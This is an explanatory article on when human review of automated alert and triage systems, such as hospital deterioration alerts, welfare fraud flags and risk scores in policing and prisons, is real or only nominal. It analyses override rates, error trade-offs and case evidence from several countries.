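# Nominal Human Oversight in Automated Alert and Triage Systems

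## What is human oversight of an alert or triage system, and when is it only nominal?

Human oversight of an automated system means that at least one person watches the system's output and can step in when something is wrong. Alert systems notify staff when a case meets a rule or passes a cut-off. Triage systems sort cases by urgency or risk, and staff use the result to decide whom to deal with first, or at all. Hospitals use such software to spot patients who are getting sicker, and welfare offices use it to pick out claims for checking. Courts, insurers and child protection agencies use similar systems. Most of these organisations say that a person, the reviewer, makes the final decision. The reviewer sees the system's output and can accept, change or reject it.

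Oversight is nominal when human review formally exists but could not, or in practice does not, change what happens. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

### One patient and one benefit claim

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, runs a deterioration index supplied by Epic, a maker of electronic health records. According to HIT Consultant (2026), the software calculates a risk score every 15 minutes from 31 variables in a patient's record, including vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. A risk score ranks cases by the predicted chance of an outcome, here serious decline or death. Scores below 30 are green, scores from 30 to 59 are yellow, and red starts at about 60. The start of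 the red range is a threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. When a patient's score crosses it, the software notifies the rapid response team, the staff who go to patients in sudden trouble, on their mobile devices, and someone on the team has to decide how to respond.

People had already made many decisions before that notification went out. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a committee started validating the tool in February 2023, looked at how often alerts fired and for which patients, and corrected for oversensitivity. The committee also chose to alert the response team rather than the attending doctor or the bedside nurse.

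The benefit claim is handled similarly. In Britain, a person who has applied for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before the first payment arrives. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a record that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published in December 2025, describes a model trained on the outcomes of past advances to estimate the probability that a new request is fraudulent. The model flags requests that score above a threshold, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel. A DWP employee then reviews all the available information and approves or declines the request. Over three years, staff rejected around 7,000 flagged requests after review, according to a letter quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25 alone.

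The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) calls human decision-making the "ultimate safeguard" and says that the model makes no automated decisions. That is true of refusals, but the department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), also mentions automatic approvals. A request that no fraud control flags is typically paid the same day, while a flagged request that a reviewer approves typically takes a day longer. Claimants benefit from the faster payment, but the threshold determines which cases a person reviews.

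### What the reviewer inherits

A false positive is a case the system wrongly flags, such as an honest claimant whose payment is then delayed. A false negative is a case it should have flagged but did not. Reviewers can do little about false negatives, because those cases never reach them. *P-WIN deployment* followed 1,005 patients in a children's intensive care unit between January and April 2026. They had 99 critical events, such as resuscitation or an unplanned breathing tube. The alert system detected 73% of these events between one and 24 hours ahead. That was better than both of the hospital's existing methods, but roughly 27 events still had no timely warning. Common early warning scores for adult patients often catch fewer than a quarter of events, according to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, though results vary a lot between hospitals.

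The number of false positives that reach the reviewer depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that truly have the condition. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate today, a base rate of 2%. The software catches 16 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 980, which is 98 patients. Staff get 114 alerts, of which 16 are correct, so the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 14%. On wards where 200 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, the same software catches 160 and wrongly flags 80, and the positive predictive value is 67%. Most of the alerts staff review are now correct, although the software is no better than before. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports that NEWS2, the standard warning score in English hospitals, produces a high number of false alarms.

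DWP publishes comparisons based on the same measure, which it calls the "true discovery rate". It counts a flag as correct if the reviewer then declines the payment, so the model would look perfect if reviewers declined every request they were sent. To partly address this, DWP does not show reviewers the risk rating or tell them that a model made the referral, and it mixes in a random sample of requests the model rated low risk. Reviewers confirmed fraud about 2.9 times as often among the high-risk requests as in the random sample. Reviewers who declined everything would have produced no gap, so this is decent evidence that they were telling cases apart. It is weaker evidence that they were right, since they could wrongly suspect the same requests the model wrongly flags.

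### Three jobs for a reviewer

"Review" covers at least three jobs. One is responding to an alert, which usually interrupts other work. At Houston Methodist, a Texas hospital system that uses the same Epic index, a warning appears when a patient's score has risen by more than seven points in eight hours and is 60 or above. Houston Methodist's *BPA*, a notice to staff, lists the possible replies: the nurse will reassess the patient and notify the provider, the nurse is not the patient's primary nurse, the provider already knows about the condition, or the nurse types in another reason. Only the first reply commits the nurse to further action. The others may be appropriate, but a log of answered alerts does not show how much thought went into each reply.

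Another job is to approve or reject the outcome the system recommends for a single case. An override is a decision that departs from the system's output, and the override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers override. The DWP employee has an unusual version of this job, because the department passes on the case but hides the recommendation.

The remaining job is choosing from a ranked list or a prioritised queue. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a tool that scans about 2 million claimant messages a month and flags those that may be urgent, so that case managers can answer them first. Staff still read the rest. The tool proposes no decision for a reviewer to reject, and a reviewer can agree with every flag while someone further down the queue waits too long. How much harm this does depends on whether staff ever reach the bottom of the queue.

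Official descriptions tend to skip over these differences and say that there is a "human in the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the phrase by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, nothing takes effect until the person acts. With a human on the loop, the system continues by default while the person watches and may step in. A rule that a manager must approve each decision sounds much like a rule that the manager has ten minutes to veto it, but if the manager is at lunch, the decision waits under the first rule and takes effect under the second.

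DWP does not pay a flagged advance until somebody decides on it, so a human is in the loop. Baum and Laux describe a clinician overseeing an intensive-care warning system as on the loop, because the alerts go out without her involvement and she can adjust the alarm thresholds or escalate a patient the system missed. She is in the loop for treatment, however, because treatment waits for her decision. Baum and Laux accept that the label depends on which process is meant. They also point out that being in the loop does not make someone an overseer if they must click "approve" on every case and do so without judgement.

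### Four conditions for real review

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight: the power to affect the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions, and intentions that fit the role. It treats time pressure as something that weakens these conditions. Time is short so often in alert and triage work that it should be a separate condition. A practical version of the list is therefore authority to change the result, information beyond the system's own output, enough time, and willingness to disagree. Oversight can become nominal if any one of these is missing.

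Human reviewers can lack the authority to override a system in practice even when the rules grant it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

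Information means having something to check the output against and knowing enough to make the comparison. A reviewer who sees only a number, or cannot tell what it means, has little basis for disagreeing with the output. The EDPS gives the example of a Basque tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner. Police officers and judges often lacked the training to interpret the scores, and sometimes followed the recommendations without evaluating them critically.

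*Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) describes Facebook content moderators who typically had a few seconds to decide on each item that users or software had flagged. The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. Confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes a moment, as the EDPS notes, but judging whether the driver is committing an offence takes longer.

Reviewers' willingness to override the system is the condition least likely to show on an organisation chart. The EDPS cites a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. The participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair system than from an unfair one, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even though they still had the power to object. Reviewers may also hold back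 because they fear the consequences of overriding a system that turns out to have been right.

Each of these conditions can be partly met. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and oversight that is adequate for ranking messages may be far from adequate for stopping someone's income.

### What the competing terms add

The EDPS distinguishes "meaningful" oversight from "effective" oversight, though many authors, including Sterz and colleagues, use the words interchangeably. Oversight is meaningful when a person is actively involved, can monitor the system in substance, and improves the quality of its decisions, so that the review is more than a formality. It is effective when the involvement has a tangible positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. The definitions overlap, since one refers to better decisions and the other to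 better outcomes, but the distinction is worth keeping because oversight can be meaningful without being very effective. A benefits officer may examine every flagged claim carefully and correct real mistakes, yet have little effect on overall fraud because most of it is in claims that were never flagged.

Wagner uses "quasi-automation" for a process that is automated in all but name, with a person included as a rubber stamp. Special rules for automated decisions may not apply once a human takes part, depending on what the law counts as taking part, so an organisation has a reason to include a person even if that person controls nothing. Wagner lists seven signs to look for. Several match the conditions above, but he also asks how qualified the reviewers are, what support they get, how far they must adapt to the system, and how much legal liability they carry. His main addition is the idea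 that a reviewer may be there to take the blame, which becomes more likely as the reviewer's liability increases.

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. The paper is concerned with what an organisation can conclude from its own records. A signature showing that someone reviewed a case may be poor evidence that anyone could have stopped a bad one. Read literally, the paper's definition is narrower than nominal oversight, because it excludes a reviewer who is able to disagree but approves cases out of habit.

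In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the term, by analogy with greenwashing, for publicity that puts a system in the best possible light by mentioning the human and leaving out the awkward facts. They object to the loop metaphor altogether. Remote control of a robot involves a real loop, with sensor readings travelling one way and instructions travelling back, but a decision system has no such return path. In everyday use, a person kept "in the loop" is merely being informed. They advise asking what effect the human has and who has evidence of it. If there is no evident effect, the claim is probably humanwashing. This test is a bit harsh on organisations that have never measured the effect, since it may still exist, but it puts the burden of proof on the people making the claim, which seems right.

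### Accepting everything, dismissing everything

Reviewers can fail by accepting nearly every output or by dismissing nearly every one. Accepting too much can result from automation bias, the psychological term for the tendency to follow a system's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. In extreme cases, the results are the same as if the software worked alone. Dismissing too much can result from alert fatigue, a lasting fall in appropriate responses as people see more alerts. When alert fatigue is severe enough, a hospital is no better off than before it bought the system, and it has the added costs and interruptions. Either way, the facts of the individual case no longer affect the result, even though records show that a person handled every case.

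Who is harmed depends on whether staff accept every alert or dismiss every alert. Honest claimants lose money when a benefits office accepts every fraud flag, while patients who really are deteriorating don't benefit from the warning when a hospital dismisses every alarm.

The override rate is hard to interpret as a sign of either problem. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Officers would produce that figure if the system was wrong one time in 20 and they caught every error, but also if they overrode one case in 20 at random. Wagner thinks it highly likely that a reviewer who only very rarely disagrees has too little agency. Kasneci and Kasneci take the sounder position that near-total approval may reflect either a strong model or a ceremonial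 review, and that the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

An organisation can check more directly by using seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases to see whether reviewers catch them. Airport security uses a similar method called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and gives screeners immediate feedback on which ones they caught or missed.

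## When can a review step make decisions better?

A reviewer who catches every seeded error can still make decisions worse if she also changes many correct outputs. Whether her review is worth having also depends on what the organisation would do without it.

### Better than what?

There are two ways to test whether oversight helps. An organisation deciding whether it needs a reviewer should compare the decisions that the person and the system make together against those the system makes alone, and one deciding whether it needs the software should compare them against those the person makes alone.

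A person and software working together can make better decisions than one of them would alone, but worse decisions than the other would. Suppose a benefits officer gets 10% of claims wrong when working alone, the software gets 5% wrong, and the two together get 7% wrong. The software has improved the officer's decisions, but the office would make fewer mistakes using the software alone. A more experienced colleague gets 3% wrong alone and 4% wrong with the same software. Her review improves on the software's decisions, but she would make fewer mistakes without the software.

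Experimental results more often resemble the less experienced officer's. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by about half a standard deviation. Only 171 of the results came with a test of the AI alone, so over 90% cannot show whether the person improved on the AI. In those 171, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. The same researchers found this pattern in 2024, in a study of mostly older, non-generative systems. Many of the tasks have little in common with triage, so the exact sizes of these effects don't carry over to a hospital ward.

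Court-related research has produced the same split. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), described in the review *Man and machine* (2026), participants who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted outcomes better than a control group but significantly worse than the algorithm. At least one experiment with physicians also makes both comparisons. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" for a combination that beats both the person alone and the system alone, and treat it as the most demanding of three standards for oversight. The least demanding is that a person can take over when the system fails.

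Some alert systems can hardly operate without people. Software that notifies a nurse cannot treat the patient, so the practical alternative to the nurse's judgement is to require the response team to attend every alert. Whether this is feasible depends on the number of alerts.

### Reviewing 1,070 alerts in one shift

If 100 of 10,000 patients (1%) are deteriorating, a system with 80% sensitivity will flag 80 of them and miss 20. If its specificity is 90%, it will correctly leave alone 90% of the other 9,900 patients and wrongly flag 990. Staff will then get 1,070 alerts, of which 80 (7.5%) are correct. One person reviewing them all in an eight-hour shift would have 27 seconds for each. Ten reviewers would have about four and a half minutes per alert, but reviewing alerts would still not find the 20 patients the system missed.

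Numbers this poor are not unusual. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined the second version of Epic's model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model ran in three Massachusetts hospitals without showing staff its scores. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of 31,951 hospital stays. The model caught 62% of those cases, with about six false alerts for every true one when each stay was counted once. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and when its predictions were assessed hour by hour, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

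Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for a few hours to give staff more time. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues studied the same model in 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing alerts for eight hours cut the volume substantially, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing, the model's ability to separate patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They attribute the drop to early false alarms that mute later, correct ones. Silencing therefore gives reviewers more time per alert but may keep them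 from seeing a correct one.

Finding cases the system missed requires reviewing some unflagged cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it was able to detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reached it when staff also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. Even when the AI flagged every error it was able to detect, it missed some types of error that only ordinary review could find. A simulation can't show how well real caseworkers would do, but the same reasoning applies to the 20 missed patients.

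### Corrections against new mistakes

For the cases a reviewer does see, there is a simple condition for her review to reduce errors. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. Let *c* be the share of wrong outputs she corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs she spoils. After her review,

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The *e*(1 − *c*) part is the errors she leaves in place, and (1 − *e*)*f* is the errors she adds. Review helps only if the total is below *e*, which means that *ec* must be larger than (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranged, this is

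*c* ÷ *f* > (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. If the system is wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer must be more than four times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one. At an error rate of 5% the ratio must exceed 19, and at 1% it must exceed 99. If an organisation buys more accurate software, the required ratio therefore rises, and reviewers whose skill has not changed may no longer meet it.

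Suppose Alice and Ben each review 10,000 outputs from a system with a 5% error rate. Both correct 40% of the wrong outputs. Alice also makes 3% of the correct outputs wrong, and Ben does this to 1%.

| | Alice | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs before review | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 200 | 200 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 285 | 95 |
| Override rate | 4.85% | 2.95% |
| Final error rate | 5.85% | 3.95% |

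On yes-or-no decisions, review reduces errors exactly when more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. Alice's overrides are right 41% of the time and Ben's 68%, so Alice makes decisions worse and Ben makes them better. But Alice overrides the system more often, so a manager who took the override rate as a sign of conscientious review would wrongly prefer her.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi call this condition "Human Correction" in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026). They prove that the combination outperforms both the person and the system if and only if this condition holds, provided that the system is more accurate than the person and the final decision always follows an answer they agree on. They also published counts from seven clinical studies, from which *e*, *c* and *f* can be calculated.

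In one study, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions with a simulated AI that was wrong about 20% of the time. They corrected 66% of its errors but overturned 20% of its right answers. Their ratio of *c* to *f* was 3.3, below the 4.1 they needed, so the final error rate was 23%, worse than the AI alone. In another study, 21 endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions with a real AI tool that was wrong 27% of the time. They corrected 42% of its errors but overturned only 5.5% of its right answers. Their final error rate was 20%, lower than both the tool's rate and their own unaided rate of 23%.

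Clinicians and AI together outperformed either alone in three of the seven studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. That may happen, but it isn't needed to explain the knee study, where the radiologists corrected most of the AI's errors. Their accuracy suffered mainly because they stuck to their own wrong first answers when the AI was right. In all seven studies, the clinicians gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's output. Reviewers who see the output first may well behave differently.

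### Ability and willingness to object

Alice could improve by getting better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, or by requiring more evidence before she overrides. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two changes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to oversight by treating an error in the output as the signal. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer distinguishes errors from correct outputs. Response bias is how readily she reports an error, given the evidence she perceives.

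The usual measure of sensitivity is *d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate), where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For a reviewer, the hit rate is *c* and the false alarm rate is *f*. Alice's sensitivity is about 1.6 and Ben's is about 2.1, so Ben is better at spotting errors. But Alice's problem is partly bias, meaning where she sets her threshold for overriding. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula for the best threshold, which depends on how common the signal is and how bad each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally bad and 5% of outputs are wrong, Alice should override only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one.

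Even if she got no better at spotting errors, that rule would have her correct about 16% of wrong outputs and wrongly change about 0.4% of right ones. The final error rate would be about 4.6%, slightly better than the system alone. She would override only about 1.2% of outputs, so Wagner, who is suspicious of reviewers who very rarely disagree, would have reason to suspect her just as her review began to reduce errors.

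When the system is much better than the reviewer, even ideal review can help only a little. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a person and an alert system that each have a sensitivity of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the system's sensitivity is 2, the same person can raise it to about 2.06 at best. If the person trusts the system too little, the two together do worse than the system alone. The calculation also assumes that the person's information is independent of the system's, so it overstates how much a reviewer who reads the same record as the software can add.

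In practice a reviewer's *c* and *f* vary. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), 801 untrained people reviewed pairs of faces, including pairs that commercial face recognition software had wrongly matched. They rejected over 90% of the false matches that got through a loose security setting, but only about 80% of those that got through the strictest setting tested. Stricter settings let through fewer false matches, but those are harder to spot.

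Edakoth and colleagues correctly conclude that human review can significantly reduce false matches, but the reviewers also failed to accept a third of the genuine matches. At those rates, and with both kinds of error weighted equally, review at the strictest setting would reduce total errors only if roughly 30% or more of the software's matches were wrong. The experiment probably overstates the problem, because the researchers chose the lowest-scoring genuine matches and three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have made reviewers more likely to answer "different".

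The way a system presents its output can also shift a reviewer's threshold. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a certain theme was present. Overall accuracy was similar with and without AI, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say yes. People who got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation showed no significant shift. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling the cases apart, but their thresholds were no different. Word puzzles are very different from fraud investigation, but if the same shift occurred there, an office could accuse more honest people while its accuracy figure stayed the same.

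### What the error rate leaves out

Counting all errors equally works especially badly for alerts. Of the 1,070 alerts in the hospital example, 92.5% are wrong. A reviewer who dismissed every one would cut the error rate among them to 7.5% but leave 80 deteriorating patients without a response. The condition can account for how serious each kind of error is if the right-hand side is multiplied by the harm of spoiling a right output, divided by the harm of leaving a wrong one in place. Dismissing every alert is worse than responding to every alert if missing a patient is more than about 12 times as harmful as responding unnecessarily, and most hospitals would surely agree that it is. Alice can also meet the condition after this adjustment. If leaving a wrong output in place is ten times as harmful as spoiling a right one, the ratio she needs falls from 19 to 1.9, and hers is 13.

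The formula also does not explain why a reviewer would be right when the system is wrong. One possible reason is that the reviewer has information the system lacks, such as something a claimant says in an interview. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that, unless the situation has some further structure, essentially any strategy for combining predictions that sometimes beats both parties must at other times do worse than both. Campagner and colleagues infer from this that a fixed rule about whom to trust is not enough, and that the combination has to respond to the particular case. Extra information can make that possible, but people do not always use it well. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, found suggestive evidence that students benefited when advisers acted on information the algorithm did not have, but it also notes that people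 with extra information often misjudge when to override. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges in which additional case details helped to predict the decisions of the judges who outperformed, but not those of the judges who underperformed. The better judges may have picked out the details that mattered.

Errors can also cluster in one group. Suppose 200 of the system's 500 wrong outputs concern members of a small minority. A reviewer who corrects all 200 of those and a reviewer who corrects 200 others have the same *c* and the same final error rate, but the second leaves every error about the minority in place. *Better Together?* (2025), a field study of child protection, found that staff who worked with an algorithm produced smaller racial and socioeconomic disparities in investigations than the algorithm would have produced alone. Whether an override corrects an unfair output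 depends on the standard of fairness, so an organisation that wants reviewers to catch such outputs has to choose a standard first, as Langer and colleagues point out.

Some reasons for review have little to do with accuracy. A person who is about to lose an income may be owed the chance to explain herself to someone who can change the decision, even if such explanations rarely change the outcome. That can justify keeping a reviewer where the software alone would make fewer mistakes, but only if the reviewer has that authority and enough time to listen, which 27 seconds per case does not allow.

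## What do reviewers do in systems already in use?

Counsellors in Polish job centres had a little over five minutes to interview an unemployed person, enter the answers and have the algorithm assign the person to one of three categories. Counsellors changed the category in only 0.58% of cases, according to labour ministry data cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

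### Keeping nearly every score

Given the stakes, one might expect counsellors to have disagreed with the software more often. About a third of unemployed people were put in the third category, which excluded them from the regular programmes, and they had no right of appeal. Counsellors who wanted to change a category had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that every change was recorded. Even so, 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one category.

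The 0.58% also leaves out the influence counsellors had before the software produced a result. The software filled in eight of the 24 answers from existing records, and the counsellor chose the rest from fixed lists that the unemployed person did not see. Homelessness was not among the 22 listed obstacles to finding work, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the lack of an address put employers off. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from a German internet research institute, describes many clerks who treated the computer's answer as final, but also some who adjusted the category to suit what the unemployed person expected. A counsellor who picks the answers with a category in mind has no reason to override the result. Counsellors can therefore influence the outcome, but they may not judge each case carefully, since a five-minute interview leaves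 about 20 seconds per question.

Police are also reported to accept about 95% of the scores from VioGén, Spain's domestic violence tool, but the figure usually cited comes from a 2014 publication. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) took the figure from that publication rather than measuring it, and Eticas had no access to the system's data. Martínez Cristóbal's *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (2026) cites Eticas for the claim that police changed only about 5% of scores. A New York Times investigation also found acceptance of about 95%, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

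Eticas also writes at one point that 95% of *officers* chose not to alter the score, which is a different claim. In Poland, for example, nearly half of the counsellors had made a change, but they changed only about one case in 170.

According to Eticas, VioGén let officers raise a score but never lower it. An officer who thought a score was too high had to leave it unchanged, and this counted as acceptance. The rule may not have covered every case. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes one in which the software rated a woman's risk as low, and Civil Guard officers recorded it as "not appreciated", the bottom level, without further enquiries. In an override rate, the officers' decision would look like independent judgement. A court ruled against the Interior Ministry in 2020 for the poor protection the woman received.

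If officers really raised 5% of VioGén's scores, a sizeable share of the women who got specific police protection may also have got it because of an override. Medium risk is the lowest level that calls for such protection, and only 5.8% of active cases were at that level or above in 2015. It's hard to be sure, because many of the changes could have been from the bottom level to the next one up, which is still below medium.

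All of this describes the old system. A revised version, VioGén-2, took effect on 30 June 2025 under an instruction from the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), the Interior Ministry's security department. The software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, and police must enter more information about her. At the end of October 2025, 85% of the 104,770 active cases were at low risk, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025). The two lowest levels together held a similar share, 87%, in 2021.

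Having fewer levels makes agreement by chance more likely. If officers had assigned levels at random in the 2021 proportions, they would have matched the software about 39% of the time, compared with about 74% using the October 2025 proportions. A 95% acceptance rate under VioGén-2 would therefore be even weaker evidence that officers had independently arrived at the same level as the software.

Catalan prisons use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that inmates will reoffend, and about 100 staff act as "validators" who check the risk level it produces. *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, published by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, quotes Jordi Camps, a Catalan justice official, who estimates that validators agree with the software "in 95% of cases, if not more". Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied the tool, describes it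 as about as accurate as human experts but more lenient. If the validators would have been stricter on their own, some of the agreement probably comes from the tool influencing their judgment. That influence could make decisions better or worse, depending on which inmates they would otherwise have held back.

### Dismissing most alerts

In an older study led by Karen Nanji of Massachusetts General Hospital, electronic prescribing software raised 157,483 alerts on about 2 million medication orders, and prescribers overrode 82,889 (53%) of them. They overrode 85% of suggestions to substitute a drug on the approved list and 77% of warnings about patient allergies, according to HealthExec's *Study*.

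This record is more useful than the Spanish and Polish ones because Nanji's team also judged whether the overrides were appropriate. About half were. If that share holds for all 82,889 overrides, prescribers correctly dismissed some 41,000 alerts and wrongly dismissed about as many. The wrong dismissals may have done more harm than the correct ones prevented, since wrongly ignoring an allergy warning can do much more harm than wrongly heeding one. The appropriateness figure covers only dismissed alerts, and some of the 74,594 alerts that prescribers did not override may also have been wrong.

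*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examines an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure, which ran in 15 American primary care clinics from February 2021 to February 2022. The alert appeared as soon as a doctor opened the patient's chart, with orders for a drug and a blood test already ticked. To get past it, the doctor had to accept it, defer it to the next visit or give a reason for overriding it.

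The alert fired 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time and deferred it 14.6% of the time, though they could also accept an order while doing either. Accepted orders then waited in a basket for a signature, so accepting one committed the doctor to little. Doctors accepted the blood test in 28% of alerts but signed only a third of those orders, so the alert directly produced a blood test about 9% of the time. They signed 12% to 14% of the accepted orders to adjust the dose of the two main types of drug. The alert also offered an electronic consultation with a kidney specialist, but nobody signed an order for one.

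The alert worked better than this evidence alone suggests. In a randomised trial, doctors who saw it signed orders in line with its advice for 49.9% of patients, against 34.6% in a comparison group for whom the same alert ran silently. Many who saw the alert probably closed it and then placed the order elsewhere in the record. A hospital that looked only at clicks inside the alert would have missed most of its effect.

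The reasons doctors gave are mixed evidence that they thought about the advice. The most common were that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. The study takes this as a sign that doctors read the advice and had good grounds to wait. That may be so, but doctors had to pick a reason from a list before they could get to the chart, and some would have picked anything. The 98 typed comments are more convincing. In one, a doctor noted that the patient had developed angioedema, a dangerous swelling, from the recommended type of drug, and in another that the patient did not have kidney disease. Another comment was a request, in capitals, to remove an alert that stopped visits from starting.

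In four cases, a doctor apparently made the opposite mistake and signed a drug order by accident. Each case came to light because the patient got in touch. One patient had found losartan, a blood pressure drug they had never taken, on their medication list. These four orders would count as successes in the alert's log.

### Deference, a good system or easy cases?

Staff may keep nearly every score because they defer to the software, because it is usually right, or because most cases are so clear that anyone would agree. The override rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the quality of review, as the example of Alice and Ben showed.

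The rate can still set a limit on how much reviewers corrected, if there is some independent estimate of how often the system is wrong. Reviewers cannot have corrected more outputs than they changed. With *e* again as the system's error rate and *c* as the share of errors corrected, this means

*c* ≤ override rate ÷ *e*

If the Polish tool put 10% of people in the wrong category, counsellors corrected at most 5.8% of its mistakes at the final step. They could have corrected half only if the tool was right almost 99% of the time. A questionnaire with ambiguous questions, filled in within five minutes, seems very unlikely to have been that accurate. Counsellors may have prevented some mistakes by choosing the answers carefully, but their formal power to change the result had very little effect.

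The result of the same calculation for RisCanvi depends on the evaluation used. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2014 official report in which the tool identified 77% of inmates who reoffended and gave a low rating to 57% of those who did not. A later analysis of the same data found that 82% of its predictions of reoffending were wrong. These figures imply that about 11% of inmates reoffended and that about 41% of ratings looked wrong afterwards. Validators who changed 5% of ratings could have corrected at most one in eight of the ratings that looked wrong.

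This count is harsh, since a medium-risk rating is not wrong just because the person does not reoffend. The Catalan authorities have also revised the tool since 2014. Euronews (2024) reports that the Spanish firm Dribia later audited it using justice ministry data from 2015 to 2020. By then its main weakness was missed cases. Martínez Cristóbal reports from the audit that the full assessment missed 72% of violent reoffenders. If violent reoffending is rare, those misses could be only a few per cent of all ratings. Validators who changed 5% of ratings could in principle have caught every one, but the acceptance rate does not show whether they did.

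High dismissal rates should be interpreted with the same care. In the earlier hospital example, 92.5% of alerts were false, so a reviewer who made no mistakes would have dismissed exactly that share. A doctor who overrode 60% of those alerts would be overriding too few. Judging whether a doctor dismissed the right alerts requires knowing which ones were wrong.

### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

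A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided that knowledge. Workers on the county's child protection hotline decide whether to send a report of abuse or neglect for investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child will be removed from home or reported again. When the removal score for any child is 18 or more, the tool flags the report, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

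Some time after the launch, the county discovered that some database queries were wrongly returning zeros, so the tool had calculated some scores from incorrect inputs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared the score workers saw with the score they should have seen for 10,946 reports from August 2016 to December 2017 where the law left the decision to the worker.

Suppose two reports both deserve a score of 16, but the fault makes the software show 11 for the second. A worker who follows only the score will investigate the second family less often. A worker who also considers the call and the family's records may notice that the second case is more serious than its score indicates, and treat the two alike. When the software shows the right score, both workers make the same decision, so their decisions don't reveal which of them relies only on the score.

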